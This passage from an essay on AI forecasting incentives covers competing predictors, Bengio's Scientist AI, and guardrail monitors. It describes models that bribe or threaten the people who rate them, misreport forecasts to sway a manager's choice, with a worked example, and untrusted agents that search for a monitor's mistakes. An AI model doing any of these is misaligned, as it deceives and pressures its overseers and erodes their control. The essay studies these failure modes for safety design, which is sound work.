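The method is slow for rare actions. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of being chosen, the organisation needs about 25,000 decisions to try it 25 times, and 25 trials give its success rate only to within about ten percentage points. An advertiser loses little by running a weak advertisement 25 times, but a hospital would have to give 25 patients a treatment that the forecasts advise against, and even one trial of a no-fly zone over a war would be unacceptable. But under the theorems on full support, no reward can guarantee an honest forecast for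 an action left out of the lottery. Hudson adds that human decision makers often don't know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and the method has to divide by those probabilities.

A decision scoring rule rewards a recommendation according to its result. It doesn't need a lottery, but it doesn't supply data about towns the company has never tried, so the company in the ten-town example could reward its model this way and still miss the best town.

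When a model's reward depends on the measured result, it can also gain by recommending shops whose managers falsify their accounts. Hudson points out in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* that a model can gain by bribing or threatening the decision maker if its reward depends on what he later reports. This matters little for a model that can only name a town, but much more for one that talks to the person who rates it.

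### Hudson and Oesterheld on competing predictors

Hudson instead proposes training two models against each other, so that neither gains from the choice itself. Both forecast the outcome of every action, and each one's reward is its own score minus the other's.

Suppose a manager judges each action by the more optimistic of two models' forecasts, and both models believe that A has a 60% chance of success and B a 10% chance. If both report this, each expects a relative score of zero whichever action he takes. If only one model rates A at 5%, he still takes A, and that model scores 0.605 below the other on average. If both rate A at 5%, he takes B and each expects a relative score of zero, but either could expect to gain 0.605 by rating A at 60%. So the manager ends up taking A, without using a lottery or telling the models what he values. Hudson proves that any scheme that achieves this while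 treating all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike must be zero-sum.

When Hudson first published the idea, Oesterheld replied that two models could achieve the same thing more simply. One recommends an action and earns a share of the result. The other forecasts what will follow from the recommendation and earns an ordinary score. This works even if the models have different beliefs.

Hudson objected that a share of the result requires a formula for the decision maker's values, and that anyone who had such a formula could train an AI on it directly. Oesterheld answered that the decision maker only has to judge the outcome after it occurs. Under Hudson's scheme, the decision maker has to compare probability distributions over all possible outcomes, which is much harder.

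Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing those distributions than to let a formula choose. Oesterheld pointed out that a single model could supply the distributions too, and be rewarded under a decision scoring rule after the person had chosen. He also worried that having people judge forecasts instead of results would reward models for finding actions whose forecasts merely look good.

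He did concede one advantage of competition after talking to Johannes Treutlein, Hudson's co-author on the proposal. It works for someone whose preferences don't reduce to an expected value, such as the parent with one sweet and two children.

Oesterheld seems right that competition isn't necessary to get an honest forecast for the best action. The better argument for competition concerns bribery and threats, because a competing forecaster has no stake in how well things turn out. But this advantage depends on both models having the same beliefs. Suppose the second model knows nothing and rates every action at 50%, and the manager averages the two forecasts. The first model expects a score of 0.02 from an honest report. If it instead rates A at 5% and B at 10%, the averages are 27.5% and 30%, the manager takes B, and the first model expects a score of 0.32.

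Two copies of one model would have the same beliefs, but Hudson notes that this solution works only if the copies reason causally. A copy that reasoned evidentially would expect its twin to match its report, so it would expect to score zero whatever it forecast and have no reason to be accurate. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scheme that works with private information and now doubts that one exists.

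Competition also reduces the need for dangerous experiments. If the models share their beliefs, the manager can randomise among only the actions he finds acceptable and still get honest forecasts of their results. This matters for training AI agents that act in the physical world, where developers can't rewind and try each option. Hudson expects developers to reward an agent's proposed actions according to their forecast outcomes. If the forecaster steered towards predictable outcomes, the agent would learn to propose predictable actions instead of good ones.

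In the toy experiment, competing networks kept improving in both accuracy and usefulness. Competition also removed steering from networks that had already learned it. When the two forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster than taking away the incentive to steer.

### A predictor without a stake

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid the incentive altogether by training a predictor that has no goals. He and his colleagues introduced this "Scientist AI" in a February 2025 paper, and he founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. Scientist AI only observes and answers questions, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

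*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in detail. The predictor is trained on a fixed dataset that records most texts as claims ("this source said X"), so that it learns to judge whether X is true instead of imitating the speaker. Its forecasts should come as close as possible to the probabilities that a careful statistician would assign from those data. Training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its forecasts. Developers may not even choose between versions by their accuracy after deployment, which rules out the kind of selection that favoured the expert's lie.

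They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. The bound multiplies the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions. That is plausible for harms that take many steps, but nobody can check it by counting the predictors.

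Hudson doubts that the premise can be met, because nobody knows how to build a system that has beliefs but no goals, and selecting for good predictors may also select for agents that behave like good predictors. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the model's stated reasoning or as a pattern of errors that hurts its performance.

Their rules address steering, but a predictor that follows them could still miss that the best town is one the company never tried. Results from deployment may enter the data for a later predictor, and those results will come mostly from actions the earlier one favoured. A well-calibrated predictor should at least report wide uncertainty about the other actions. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

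### Choosing by forecast is still choosing

A system can pursue a goal even if its predictor has none. Software that gets a profit forecast for every plan and carries out the highest-rated one is pursuing profit. If an honest predictor forecasts that a fraud would go unnoticed and make the most profit, the software will choose the fraud. The same is true of a manager who always picks the plan with the highest forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the predictor, and that someone can build an agent around it.

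In some designs, a rule written in code separate from the predictor selects the action, and a guardrail blocks an action if the predictor gives it too high a probability of harm. The advantage over an agent that learned its goals and forecasts together is that people can read the rule, change it, and ask about consequences other than profit before they act.

How much safety the guardrail adds depends on how many options the rule searches. Suppose a manager writes two plans, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, and the guardrail catches 99.9% of harmful plans. The chance that a harmful plan gets through is about one in 50,000. Now suppose software generates a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful and more profitable than any harmless one. About ten harmful plans get past the same guardrail, and the rule picks one of them. Any large search favours plans that the predictor misjudges,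 as with the optimizer's curse in shop revenues, so the guardrail has to be far more reliable for a system that generates its own options.

Bengio told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that in the short term the predictor could monitor the untrusted agents that companies already run. The next step in his research programme is to design an agent on the same principles. Monitoring may be the easier job, since the predictor only has to estimate whether an action will do harm. But if the untrusted agent learns which actions get through, it is in effect searching for the predictor's mistakes.
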